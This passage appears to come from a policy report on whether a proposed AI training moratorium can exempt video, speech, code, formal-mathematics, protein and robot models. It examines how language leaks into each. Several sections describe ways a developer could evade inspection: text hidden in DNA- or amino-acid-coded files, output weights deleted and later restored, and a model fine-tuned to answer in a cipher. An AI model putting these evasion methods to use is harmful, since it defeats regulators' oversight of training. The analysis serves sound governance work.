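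| Dreamer 4 | Words on the game's screens | One of 20 labels | Game video, keystrokes and mouse movements |
| Veo 3 | Descriptions of videos, and speech | Typed prompt, which a language model rewrites | Video with speech |
| Genie 4 | Text and speech | Typed prompt, which Gemini adapts | Video with speech |

(A model that follows written prompts and produces speech must have learned both from somewhere, so the third column largely settles the second for Veo 3 and Genie 4.)

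Veo 3 and Genie 4 would fail both criteria. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 are close to passing, but a literal ban on natural language in training would bar them too, because internet videos often contain subtitles, shop signs and slides. Even silent video can show people using sign language.

One inspector watching 2,000 hours of video a year would need 500 years to watch a million hours, so software would have to find the language in the videos, and it would miss some. Resolution might be easier to check. Most of V-JEPA 2's training used frames of 256 × 256 pixels, at which ordinary subtitles are mostly illegible. A resolution limit would block small print but not large signs or sign language, and it would make the model worse at its intended tasks.

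The soundtrack is easier to remove, and a drafter should require its removal. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of constant talk would contain 9 billion words. That is well under 1% of the text developers would normally use to train a language model as large as the largest ESM3 model, but it would be enough to teach a smaller model a good deal of English.

### A model that learned to talk without reading

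A ban on training with text would allow the Generative Spoken Language Model, even though it can talk. Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues described the model in *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (2021) and built it from three parts. The first part sorts the sounds in recordings into 50, 100 or 200 kinds, producing a sequence that the researchers call pseudo-text. The second learns to predict the next sound in a sequence, as a chatbot does with words. The third turns the predicted sequence back into speech.

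Some versions came close to systems that used text. A model like this also learns things that writing leaves out. *textless-lib* (2022) mentions intonation, laughter and the speaker's identity, all of which would help an AI persuade someone.

Speech models are still far behind text models in what they can say. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) surveys later speech models and finds that they still have limited performance on tasks that depend on linguistic content. One of them, TWIST, improved by starting from a text model's weights, which would violate even a ban that covered only text data.

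Part of the difficulty is that speech takes many more tokens than text. At a common rate of 50 tokens a second, a two-second phrase of five words becomes 100 tokens, compared with six or seven as text. For a model of a given size, training computation is usually estimated as proportional to the number of tokens, so training on the same sentences as speech would take about fifteen times as much. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore restrict speech models much more than text models, but an exemption that covered speech would remove that limit for them.

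### What makes a driving model a driving model?

The draft agreement names self-driving vehicles among the activities that could receive a carve-out. At first sight they look like an easy case, because a driving model takes in pictures of roads, outputs steering and braking, and can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

A strict ban on natural language in training data would prevent self-driving cars from learning to read a sign that says "road closed". The drafter would have to allow the words that appear on roads, so the data would contain some English. That seems harmless, since a model could learn little about network security from traffic signs.

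The harder problem is that companies no longer need to build driving models from road data alone. According to The Free Press Journal, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a world model that simulates driving. This makes sense for safety because cars rarely record floods or head-on collisions, while a general video model has been trained on plenty of both. LeCun's question about how a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours also suggests that general training helps, because the teenager has already spent years learning how the world works.

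V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of general video and only 62 hours of robot data, a ratio of less than one part in 16,000. If a company trained a driving model in the same proportions and applied for an exemption, it could truthfully say that the model's purpose was driving, even though nearly everything in the weights came from videos of people cooking, talking and fixing things. Anyone with a copy could train it for another purpose with another 62 hours of data.

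A driving model can have the same network design as a general one, and its purpose can be changed later, so an inspector would have to look at the training data and the starting weights to tell them apart. A model that started from random weights and was trained only on data from vehicle cameras and sensors would learn about roads and how pedestrians move, but not much else. A model that started from Genie 3's weights would be a general video model with further training on driving.

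Such a rule might restrict the industry less than it seems to. The model in the car is probably too small to need an exemption, because it has to react many times a second on a computer that fits in the car. The simulator runs in a data centre without those limits, so an exemption for self-driving would mainly benefit the simulator, which is also the part that most resembles a general world model.

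## Do code, formal mathematics and chemical notation count as language?

If "natural language" means what people speak, write or sign, a ban on it in training data might exempt a model trained only on computer code. That would be strange for a moratorium, because people build AI by writing code. A drafter also has to decide whether the ban covers mathematical proofs, chemical formulas and gene sequences, which a model also processes as strings of tokens.

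### Four tests for a notation

A rule-maker could call a notation a language if people use it to communicate with each other, if it contains words, if it can describe any subject, or if it can express any computation.

In Python, a common programming language, `def area(width, height): return width * height` defines a function called "area" that takes two numbers and gives back their product.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. In `theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`, the part before `:=` states that two whole numbers have the same sum in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here only applies a theorem from Lean's library.

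SMILES is a way to write a molecule as a line of text. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is `CC(=O)O`. Each C is a carbon atom, each O is an oxygen atom, the equals sign is a double bond, and the brackets enclose a side branch. Chemists leave out most hydrogen atoms because the rules of bonding imply them. A pair of matching digits closes a ring, so benzene is `c1ccccc1`.

DNA has four letters, and a cell reads a gene three letters at a time. It translates `ATGGCCTGG` into the amino acids methionine, alanine and tryptophan, which biologists write as `MAW`.

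| Notation | Do people communicate in it? | Does it contain words? | Can it describe any subject? | Can it express any computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes | Only in its names, comments and quoted text | Yes |
| Lean proofs | Yes | Yes | Only in its names and comments, apart from mathematics | Yes |
| SMILES | Only to identify molecules | No | No | No |
| DNA sequences | Only to identify sequences | No | No | No |
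| Protein sequences | Only to identify sequences | No | No | No |

The weakest of these tests is whether people use the notation to communicate. Chemists send each other SMILES strings and chess players publish their moves, so applying the test strictly would bar a lot of harmless data. Testing for words is easier because software can search for them, but a developer can remove the words from code without breaking the program.

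The ability to describe any subject comes closest to what people mean by natural language. A drafter has to judge whether a notation has this ability by how people normally use it, because any alphabet can encode English. If A, C, G and T stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, the standard computer code for "HI" becomes CAGACAGC. A developer could hide a library of English text this way in a file labeled as DNA, so an inspector should check that the sequences match known organisms or a documented source.

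The computation test separates code and Lean from the scientific notations, but it also, oddly, groups some cellular automata with code. These simple grids, which researchers have used as a first stage of training, can in principle carry out any computation. HTML, the notation for web pages, fails the test because it can't do so on its own, even though most web pages are full of English. A drafter would do better to name programming languages than to rely on what a notation can compute.

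### How much of code is English?

Most of the characters in ordinary code belong to words. In *Concise and consistent naming*, Deissenboeck and Pizka (2006) counted the tokens in Eclipse, a programming tool with 2.7 million lines of Java. Names that programmers chose made up 33% of the tokens and 72% of the characters. Java's keywords, such as "if" and "return", made up another 13% of the characters.

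That count doesn't include comments, the notes programmers write for each other, which the computer ignores. *Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured them in the ten main languages of StarCoder, a large collection of public code. Comments made up 16.7% of the characters on average, ranging from 12% in PHP to 22% in Python. The paper's figures add up to about 52 billion characters of comments, or roughly ten billion words if they were all prose.

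Developers also tend to count a good deal of plain English as code. For *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) gathered 139 billion tokens of code in programming languages and 180 billion in formats such as HTML and Markdown, which programmers use for web pages and instruction manuals. An exemption for "code" that included these files would allow training on a great deal of ordinary writing.

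Models that write code also write English, in comments. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) reports that, in the baseline condition, comments made up 16% of the code from gpt-oss-120B, 38% from Qwen3-235B and under 1% from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. With different instructions about comments, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 78%. A model that outputs only valid programs could therefore write an essay by putting a comment sign in front of each line.

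### What remains after the words are gone

Removing the comments is easy, and Song and colleagues did it automatically for StarCoder's Python files, which shrank from 20.8 to 16.7 billion tokens. Names are harder to remove completely. A developer can replace the names a program defines, so that the function above becomes `def f1(v1, v2): return v1 * v2`, but names from outside libraries have to stay the same or the program won't run. Error messages and other quoted text also remain.

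Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how well language models understand code after such renaming. They gave GPT-4o a program for the game Minesweeper. With the original names, the model recognised the game and explained how to win. With meaningless names, it described the program line by line and never worked out that it was a game. Across a set of similar programs, GPT-4o's summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them, while DeepSeek V3's score fell only from 87.7 to 76.7. (GPT-4o was also the judge, so the exact scores deserve some caution.)

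Renaming hardly worsened the summaries of programming contest solutions. Contest programmers mostly use one-letter names anyway, and a program's structure is enough to show, for example, that it turns a string into a palindrome. But renaming lowered a model's first-try accuracy at predicting these programs' output from 85.4% to 71.2%. Names don't affect the output, so Le and colleagues suspect that models partly recall familiar programs from the names in them instead of working through the code.

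These models were trained on code with meaningful names, so the results don't show how well a model would perform if it were trained without any. Such a model couldn't rely on names and might learn to follow the code's structure better. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) points out that misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones, because they can make a reader confident in a wrong interpretation.

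Code models seem to lose fairly little when comments are left out of their training data. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that training with comments made little difference when models had to repair code that had none. Comments in the broken code helped a lot. A version of DeepSeek-Coder trained with comments gave exactly the right fix 12.8% of the time when the code included them and 5.1% when it didn't. Song and colleagues also found that adding more comments to the training data made several models better at writing programs from English descriptions, but an exempt model shouldn't be doing that task.

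To qualify for an exemption, a developer could strip the comments from the training data and still get a capable programming model.

### Code improves reasoning about other things

Companies include code in the training data even of models that aren't mainly for programming. Aryabumi and colleagues report that code made up 4.5% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. They trained 64 small models to test how code in the training data affects reasoning in English, answers to factual questions and programming.

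In one experiment, researchers trained six models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. The model with 25% code was the best at reasoning, 3.4% better than the one with none. The model trained only on code was 18.3% worse at reasoning than the text-only model and 86% worse on facts.

Another experiment is more relevant to an exemption, because some of the models learned from code before they learned from text:

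| Training data | Reasoning in English | Factual questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion tokens of text | 49.0 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| 200 billion tokens of code | 44.7 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| 200 billion of code, then 180 billion of text and 20 billion of code | 53.3 | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The code-only model did surprisingly well at reasoning in English. It had presumably learned some English from comments and names in the code, and from the web pages and manuals that made up a fifth of its data. But its score of 44.7 is less impressive than it looks, because most of these tests are multiple choice and guessing alone gets a good share of the answers right.

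Its poor score on facts also offers limited reassurance because the questions were general trivia. Public code contains little about novels or capital cities but a great deal about networks, passwords and how to train a neural network, which are the subjects that should matter for a moratorium.

The model that started on code used less than half as much text as the text-only model, but matched it on facts and beat it at reasoning. If code were exempt, the first half of the training wouldn't count toward the limit. Saving 55% of the text would let a developer match a text-only run 2.2 times the size of the limit, by the same arithmetic as for brackets and automata. The true saving may be smaller, because the text-only model might have reached much the same scores well before its 400-billionth token. Unlike the bracket training, the code stage was as long as the text stage, so exempting code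 would make a real difference to what a developer could train.

Newer experiments test which part of the code helps. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming exercises damaged in different ways. In some versions they removed comments, replaced names with placeholders or swapped keywords for nonsense. In others they broke up the structure, for example by deleting all spaces and line breaks.

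Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its words, especially on mathematics and programming, and the difference tended to be greater in larger models. Comments about astrology or imaginary bugs often did little harm. Models that learned from the same solutions written as steps in English generally did worst. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) also finds signs that the structural complexity of code affects how much it improves reasoning.

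All the models in the experiments by Waheed and colleagues had already been trained on English, so the experiments measure only what a little extra training adds. Still, if code helps train a general reasoner mainly through its structure, removing the English from code would preserve much of that benefit.

### Why a code-only model matters most to a moratorium

A code-only model could help build AI without handling an English sentence. An AI developer could give it a slow program and a set of tests, and ask for a faster program that passes them. The request and the answer would both consist entirely of code. The same method works for a program that trains a neural network, where the goal can be a lower loss after an hour of training.

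This kind of work can also be checked automatically, by testing whether a program works and timing how fast it runs, so a model can improve by trial and error without any human-written text. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaDev, a system that learned to build programs one machine instruction at a time as a game, had found faster ways to sort short lists. The maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted them. AlphaDev worked on very short programs, and nobody has shown that a large model could learn to improve whole training systems this way, but code is the type of data most likely to make that possible.

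Training on code may also make a model better at operating other software. Chatbots do this through tool calls, which are short structured commands. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that code-heavy training makes small models better at tool calls because the commands consist mostly of braces, quotation marks and colons, which are common in code and rare in prose.

If the moratorium is meant to stop AI that builds AI, the exemption should exclude code even if the developer has removed every English word from it. This would hinder science very little, since a protein or weather model can learn its subject without training on any programs. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models reportedly treat code as text, although the Commission's FAQ only mentions "language (text or audio)".

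### Geometry without English

Formal mathematics is a harder case than code, because a system that proves theorems can be very narrow. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, shows how much such a system can do without any natural language.

A computer program drew random diagrams of points, lines and circles, and a second program applied the rules of geometry to work out everything that had to be true of each one. The program then traced each conclusion back to the parts of the diagram its proof needed. Some proofs used a point that the theorem didn't mention. Adding such a point is often the creative step in a geometry proof, much as drawing an extra line through a triangle can make the answer obvious. The process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which roughly 9 million needed an extra point.

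The researchers then trained a transformer with about 150 million parameters to write these proofs. Given a new problem, the rule-based program deduces whatever it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the transformer generates a new point and the program runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, while the rule-based program alone solved 14.

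The transformer was not trained on English, although its developers call it a language model. People translated the Olympiad problems into its notation by hand. It would qualify for an exemption that bans natural language in both training data and outputs, but it is far too small to need one.

### Where language entered AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, covers algebra, number theory and other parts of mathematics. Its developers described it in *Nature* in 2025. It writes its proofs in Lean, but it depended on natural language at several stages of its training:

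1. The developers pretrained a network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. They fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A translator based on the language model Gemini turned about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical English into about 80 million statements in Lean. There are so many because it made several versions of each problem.
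4. The network tried to prove or disprove these statements. Lean checked each attempt, and training made the successful steps more likely.

For the hardest problems, a language model also wrote many variations, which AlphaProof practised on before returning to the originals. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems that weren't about geometry, including the contest's hardest, although some took up to three days. People had again translated the problems by hand.

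The finished network outputs only steps in a Lean proof. If Lean doesn't count as language, the network meets the output-modality criterion, but it fails the data-domain criterion because of its pretraining. An inspector who looked only at the 80 million practice problems would find no English in them and might not realise that a language model had written them.

A developer could try to build a similar system without English. The method worked for geometry because random diagrams yield endless theorems, many of them interesting. In the rest of mathematics, random statements are mostly trivial or pointless, which is presumably why the developers started from problems that people had thought worth posing.

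Most of the strongest provers since then have used more natural language. In 2025 Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six Olympiad problems with proofs that Lean checked. It plans a proof in informal mathematical language, breaks it into smaller claims and proves them formally. In January 2026 it produced a Lean proof for a version of an open problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, based on an argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in English. A ban on language models would therefore set this field back, though it would still allow methods like AlphaGeometry's.

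Exempting Lean data as "mathematics" would also be risky because Lean is a full programming language, which people use to write software and prove that it works. A drafter who excludes code from the exemption has to exclude Lean too, or at least exempt only Lean proofs about a named branch of mathematics.

### The words in scientific data

The data that most people want to exempt also contains more language than its description suggests. A protein database usually stores each sequence under a line of text. The entry for part of human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, begins like this:

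`>sp|P69905|HBA_HUMAN Hemoglobin subunit alpha OS=Homo sapiens OX=9606 GN=HBA1 PE=1 SV=2`

That line has 87 characters and the protein has 142 amino acids, so more than a third of the entry isn't protein sequence. An inspector who applied the rule literally would have to reject the file. But every line of this kind starts with the same character, so a developer can delete them all with one short command, and a model that only predicts amino acids loses nothing.

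Other formats contain fuller sentences. GenBank, a public DNA database, includes the titles of scientific papers and submitters' notes. Files of SMILES strings often give each molecule's name beside its string. A developer can easily remove this text by keeping only the sequence field, and an inspector can confirm that nothing else remains.

The keywords in ESM3's training data are harder to remove because the model was meant to learn from them. Its developers took public databases' descriptions of what each part of a protein does, split them into single words and pairs of words, and built a vocabulary of about 68,000 keywords. They then compressed the keywords for each position in the protein into a few numbers. These numbers preserve which keywords apply there, but not word order or grammar. A model could learn from them that a certain shape goes with the word "kinase" (a type of enzyme),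 but not how to write a sentence about kinases.

Without function keywords in its training data, ESM3 could still learn from protein sequences and structures, but its users could no longer request a protein by naming its function. An exemption could prevent this loss by allowing a fixed list of technical terms. The list would have to be public and closed, because a developer who could choose any 68,000 words and keep them in order could write almost anything.

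Medical images have text in the picture itself. An ultrasound image may show the patient's name, the date and the hospital, and an X-ray often has a letter L or R to mark the side of the body. The image file also has fields for the doctor's comments. Hospitals already remove much of this text to protect patients' privacy. They can delete the fields, but they need software to find and cover text in the picture. The software sometimes misses a word or hides part of the anatomy.

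Removing text from medical images can improve a model trained on them. In 2018 researchers in New York found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from the markers in the corner. Since some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, the network could do well by recognising the hospital, and it did worse on X-rays from hospitals it hadn't been trained on.

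The radiologist's report is hard to replace because it records what a trained doctor saw in the image. Without it, someone has to label the disease by hand. A developer could convert the reports into a fixed set of codes, such as "pneumonia, left lung", and train on those. The codes would leave out the doctor's doubts and explanations, so the model might be worse at unusual cases, but it would have no sentences to learn from.

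## Can a regulator say which models produce language?

A neural network outputs numbers, and a separate program turns them into words, pictures, sound or the movements of a robot. In many recent models, one output layer produces the numbers for several of these. A regulator can't tell by looking at such a network whether it is a "language model", and has to decide what "cannot output natural language" means.

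### One numbered list for everything

*Emu3* (2024) describes a clear example, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built for text, images and video. Its ordinary text tokenizer splits a sentence into pieces and gives each piece a number. For images, the developers trained a second tokenizer. Roughly speaking, it divides a 512 × 512 pixel picture into a 64 × 64 grid of squares and replaces each square with the closest match from a codebook of 32,768 patterns. The picture becomes 4,096 numbers, which a decoder can turn back into nearly the same picture.

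The developers put both sets in one list, with 151,854 tokens for text and 32,768 for images, or 184,622 in all. The transformer then works as it does in a chatbot. At each step it gives every token on the list a probability, so the next token can be part of a word or part of a picture. The loss is also the usual one, except that image tokens count half, because there are so many of them that they would otherwise dominate the training:

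loss = −Σ wᵢ × log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens), with w = 1 for text and 0.5 for images

Whether the model learns to read language or write it depends on the order of the data. If a caption comes before its picture, the model learns to draw what the caption describes, and if it comes after, the model learns to describe the picture. Emu3's training data included both orders.

A tokenizer can handle sound the same way, by matching short slices of a recording to a codebook. For a robot, developers divide the range of each movement into small, numbered steps. *ReasonUni* (2026) explains that in a similar model of text and images, the shared transformer works out the content and layout of a picture, while the decoder only converts the tokens into pixels. Inspecting the decoder would therefore reveal little about what the model has learned.

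### Models that take in and put out almost anything

Meta's Chameleon (2024), an early model of this kind, could mix text and images in both its input and its output. *4M-21* (Bachmann, Kar and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 21 kinds of data, including captions, depth maps, outlines and human poses. The model fills in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one, and it can produce any of the 21 kinds from any combination of the others. It also uses its text tokenizer for data that isn't language, such as colour palettes and the positions of boxes around objects. A regulator who treated every text tokenizer as a sign of language would mistake those outputs for language.

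Newer models are much larger. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a 34.1-billion-parameter successor to Emu3, trained on about 13 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from 63 million internet videos. By the usual formula, training took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu with about a trillion parameters, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a model from NVIDIA that adds robot actions. *AR-Omni* (2026) puts text, speech and images in a single vocabulary.

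Some models accept more kinds of data than they output. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) each present a model that answers mainly in language. The model in *OmniGen-AR* (2026) follows written instructions but outputs only images.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Text, images | Text, images |
| 4M-21 | 21 kinds of data, including captions | Any of the 21 |
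| Emu3 | Text, images, video | Text, images, video |
| Emu3.5 | Text, images | Text, images |
| AR-Omni | Text, speech, images | Text, speech, images |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images, video, audio |
| Cosmos 3 | Text, images, video, audio, actions | Text, images, video, audio, actions |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Text, images, video, audio | Text, speech |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Text, images, video, audio | Text |
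| OmniGen-AR | Text, images | Images |

If a regulator asked Baidu to remove the part of ERNIE 5.0 that handles language, that part would probably be very difficult to isolate. The model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them without regard to whether the token represents a word or a sound. Baidu's researchers found that the experts specialised mostly by task, not by type of data.

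Cosmos 3 is easier to separate into parts. It predicts words one token at a time, generates everything else by removing noise, and uses separate sets of weights for the two. But the weights that generate words also process the user's instructions, and the rest of the network uses them at every layer, so removing them would probably ruin the video generator too.

Most models that an output test would exempt have learned from text. *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists about 80 models that can run on its program, which is built for models with many kinds of output. Nearly all accept text, but only about ten output it. More than twenty output only speech, and most of the rest output images or video. The list isn't representative, since people usually run ordinary chatbots on other software. It also shows no text output for Cosmos 3, although that model can write. The entry describes how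 the program runs the model, so a regulator who relied on it would exempt a model that produces language.

### RT-2 and the robot's vocabulary

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, turned language models into robot controllers without adding any new layers. They started with two existing models that answer questions about pictures, the larger of which had 55 billion parameters. They described each movement of the robot's arm with eight numbers: one for whether the task is finished, three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. Each number after the first is a whole number from 0 to 255.

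Each model then needed 256 tokens to represent those steps. One model already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the researchers used those. In the other, they reassigned the 256 tokens that appeared least often in text. They trained both models on robot recordings together with the original web data, so that each model used the same weights to answer questions and move the arm.

In the first model, the token "128" can be the answer to a sum or a command to keep the arm nearly still. Nothing in the output layer distinguishes the two. To keep the robot from receiving a sentence when it needs a movement, the researchers added a sampling rule for robot tasks:

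p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (total probability of all movement tokens) if t is a movement token, and 0 if it isn't

The rule only discards part of the model's output and doesn't change its weights. When someone asks an ordinary question about a picture, the program doesn't apply the rule, and the model answers in words.

The robot's movements also depended on what the model had learned from the web. When researchers asked it to move a drink can to a picture of a named celebrity, the largest RT-2 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 20% for an earlier robot model that hadn't learned from web data. The robot recordings contained nothing about celebrities. An inspector who saw only the strings of eight numbers that the model produced would not know that it could recognise celebrities such as Taylor Swift.

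Brohan and colleagues also trained one version for a few hundred more steps to write a short plan before each movement. Told to bring a drink, it wrote that it would pick up a can of 7up, then output the eight numbers for the movement. Its main robot training had taken a million steps, so it needed very little extra training to use words and movements together.

Other developers have copied the method. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how OpenVLA, a robot model, reuses the 256 rarest tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama. The model in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) has extra tokens for movements and outputs them along with a sentence about what the robot is doing. *TOAST* (2026) shows that researchers are still improving this approach.

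According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), many recent robots instead pass features from a pretrained vision-language model to a separate network, which generates the movements. That network outputs no words, so a regulator who examined only the last stage would exempt the robot, even though most of its knowledge may come from the language model in the stage before. Some robots also use language in an intermediate step. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) mentions one, π0.5, that uses written plans to make beds. The drafter would have to say whether a sentence that never leaves the machine counts as output.

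### Words in pictures and sound

An image generator can produce language by drawing it. Emu3.5 can fill a picture with dense, readable text, and its developers report that it does this better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

An image generator can draw words without composing them, though. If a user asks for a shop sign that says "bakery", the generator only has to spell a word from the prompt. To answer a question with a page of handwriting, it also has to compose the answer, which many image generators would do badly. Emu3.5 learned from a huge number of transcripts and can write text directly, so it's much more likely to succeed. Both kinds of generator output pixels, so a regulator can't tell them apart by output format alone.

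Filtering out pictures that contain text wouldn't solve this. Emu3's developers removed video clips with too much text. That may well make a model worse at drawing words, but Emu3 still learned language from captions and ordinary documents.

A model can even learn language without a list of words. In 2022 researchers trained a model called PIXEL on pictures of English text from Wikipedia and books, by hiding patches of each picture and having the model redraw them. PIXEL was small and couldn't hold a conversation, but it learned enough English to do reasonably well on standard language tests. Because it has no vocabulary, it would look like an image model under a rule based on vocabulary.

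Speech is simpler, because a drafter can just include it, as the European Commission does. A rule that left speech out would miss models such as PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat, which listen to a person and reply aloud. The vLLM-Omni list gives speech as their only output. Including speech would also deny the exemption to text-to-speech programs, which read aloud what somebody else has written, but this would do little harm because most of them are too small to need an exemption.

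### Spelling English with amino acids

A drafter might require that a model's output be impossible to read as English. No protein model would meet this requirement, because amino acids can encode English just as DNA letters can.

Take the 20 standard amino acids in alphabetical order of their one-letter codes, A C D E F G H I K L M N P Q R S T V W Y, and number them from 0 to 19. Twenty symbols are too few for the 26 letters of the English alphabet, but pairs of them give 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. Number the English letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z, and write each one as a pair:

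letter = 20 × first amino acid + second amino acid

R is number 17, or 20 × 0 + 17, which makes the pair AV. U is number 20, or 20 × 1 + 0, which makes CA, and N is number 13, which makes AQ. The word RUN becomes AVCAAQ, a valid string of amino acids. English text on a computer uses 95 characters, counting capitals, digits, punctuation and the space, which leaves 305 pairs for common words such as "the". At one character per pair, a protein of 400 amino acids could hold about two sentences.

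Any model with at least two possible outputs can encode text. A cancer scanner that prints only "benign" or "malignant" could spell out a novel in a two-symbol code, given enough scans. A rule that barred every output that could carry a code would therefore bar the outputs of all these models, including the scanner.

But a model also has to put the symbols in the right order, and one that never learned English could do that only by luck. If every pair of amino acids were equally likely, a particular message of 20 characters would turn up about once in 400²⁰, or 10⁵², attempts. ESM3 favours amino acids that make plausible proteins instead of choosing at random, but that has nothing to do with English spelling, so a user who decoded its output would get gibberish.

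A model that has already learned English could use such a code. In 2024 researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-4 to understand requests and answer them in a letter-substitution code. If a developer limited a language model's output to the letters of amino acids, similar training could presumably teach it the pairs above, since it would only have to learn a new way to spell.

Codes can therefore make an output criterion fail only when the model has learned language, in its original training or later. The 400 pairs don't cause this problem for a model trained only on protein sequences.

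### Three readings of the criterion

"Cannot output natural language" could mean that the interface blocks words, that the model's vocabulary contains no words, or that the model never learned language.

| Reading | Who could undo it | Effort | Harmless models it would bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface blocks words | Whoever runs the model | Changing a setting | Few, except tools that have to write, such as transcribers |
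| The vocabulary has no words | Anyone with the weights | Restoring part of the output layer, and perhaps brief training | Also scientific models that borrowed a text tokenizer |
| The model never learned language | Anyone with the weights, a great deal of text and many chips | Teaching the model a language | Also captioned-image generators and robots that follow instructions |

RT-2 meets the interface reading whenever its sampling rule is on, but whoever runs the model can turn the rule off without any training. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, its customers can't do this, but its staff and anyone who steals a copy of the weights can. Blocking an output may require little change to a system. *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* describes a program that can skip a model's speech stages when a user asks for text only, while keeping the weights for those stages in memory for the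 next user who wants speech.

An inspector can't check a model's interface before training, because nobody has built it yet. After training, the inspector could test the model with the benchmark in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), which has 893 prompts that ask for text, audio, images, video or documents in various combinations. A paragraph in reply to any of them would show that a supposedly wordless model can produce language. Without such a reply, the inspector still wouldn't know what the model could do if any block on its text output were removed.

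The vocabulary is easier to check in advance, because an inspector can read the list. But if a model has learned language, its developer can also easily restore words that were removed. In Emu3.5, each token has 5,120 weights in the output layer, so the 151,854 text tokens account for about 780 million weights, or 2.3% of the model. A developer could copy these weights, delete them from the model to qualify for the exemption, and restore them afterwards. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) presents a model in which this would be even simpler, because images have their own output layer and text uses the underlying language model's original one.

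Something similar has already happened with images. Meta disabled Chameleon's ability to output images before releasing its weights in 2024. Within weeks, outside researchers restored that ability by fine-tuning a small part of the output layer on about 6,000 images. The rest of the network had evidently kept most of what it had learned about images. Language would probably not be much harder to restore.

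The vocabulary reading can also bar a model that has no language ability to restore. A team that trains a model on chess games might use a text tokenizer because it's free and already works. The tokenizer's vocabulary would contain tens of thousands of English words that never appeared in the training data. The team could easily avoid this mistaken ban by using a smaller vocabulary. For ESM3's keywords, the drafter could allow the same closed list of technical terms in the vocabulary as in the training data.

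Under the strictest reading, where the model must never have learned language, adding words to the vocabulary achieves nothing unless someone also teaches the model English. For a model the size of the largest ESM3, training on the usual 2 trillion or so tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would itself be a prohibited training run. A developer could use less compute and get a model that writes less well, or connect the protein model to a separate language model and avoid teaching it English.

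This protection would also bar harmless models, such as image generators trained on captions and X-ray models trained on doctors' notes. RT-2 gives some idea of what robots would lose. Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch on robot data, and it succeeded at 9% of tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The same network succeeded at 44% when it started from weights trained on the web and kept learning from web data alongside the robot recordings. (The web data included pictures as well as text, so language may account for only part of the difference.)

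An inspector applying the strictest reading has to search the training data for language, which a data-domain criterion already requires. The other two readings don't require this search, but they let a developer train a model on the whole internet and still qualify for the exemption by removing its language output at the end.

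## What does it cost to attach a language interface to a scientific model?

A developer can question a protein model in English without training it on English, by connecting it to an existing language model through a small trained component called an adapter. Training an adapter can take about a day on a single machine with eight chips, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

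A language model paired with a scientific model can do some tasks better than either model alone, but the pair's general ability seems to come almost entirely from the language model. In some pairs, the language model barely uses the scientific model.

### How an adapter works

A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding. Everything after that step works on these lists of numbers, so the model will also accept a list that doesn't belong to any word. An adapter supplies such lists. To connect a protein model this way, a developer would do the following:

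1. Run a protein through the protein model and take its internal vector *zᵢ* at each position *i*. In the largest ESM3, each vector has 6,144 numbers.
2. Multiply each vector by a grid of weights *W*, which turns it into a list of the length the language model expects: hᵢ = W × zᵢ.
3. Place these lists next to the embeddings of a question, such as "What does this protein do?", and have the language model predict the answer.
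4. Adjust *W* to make the correct answer more likely, and repeat with many proteins.

The loss is the usual one for a chatbot:

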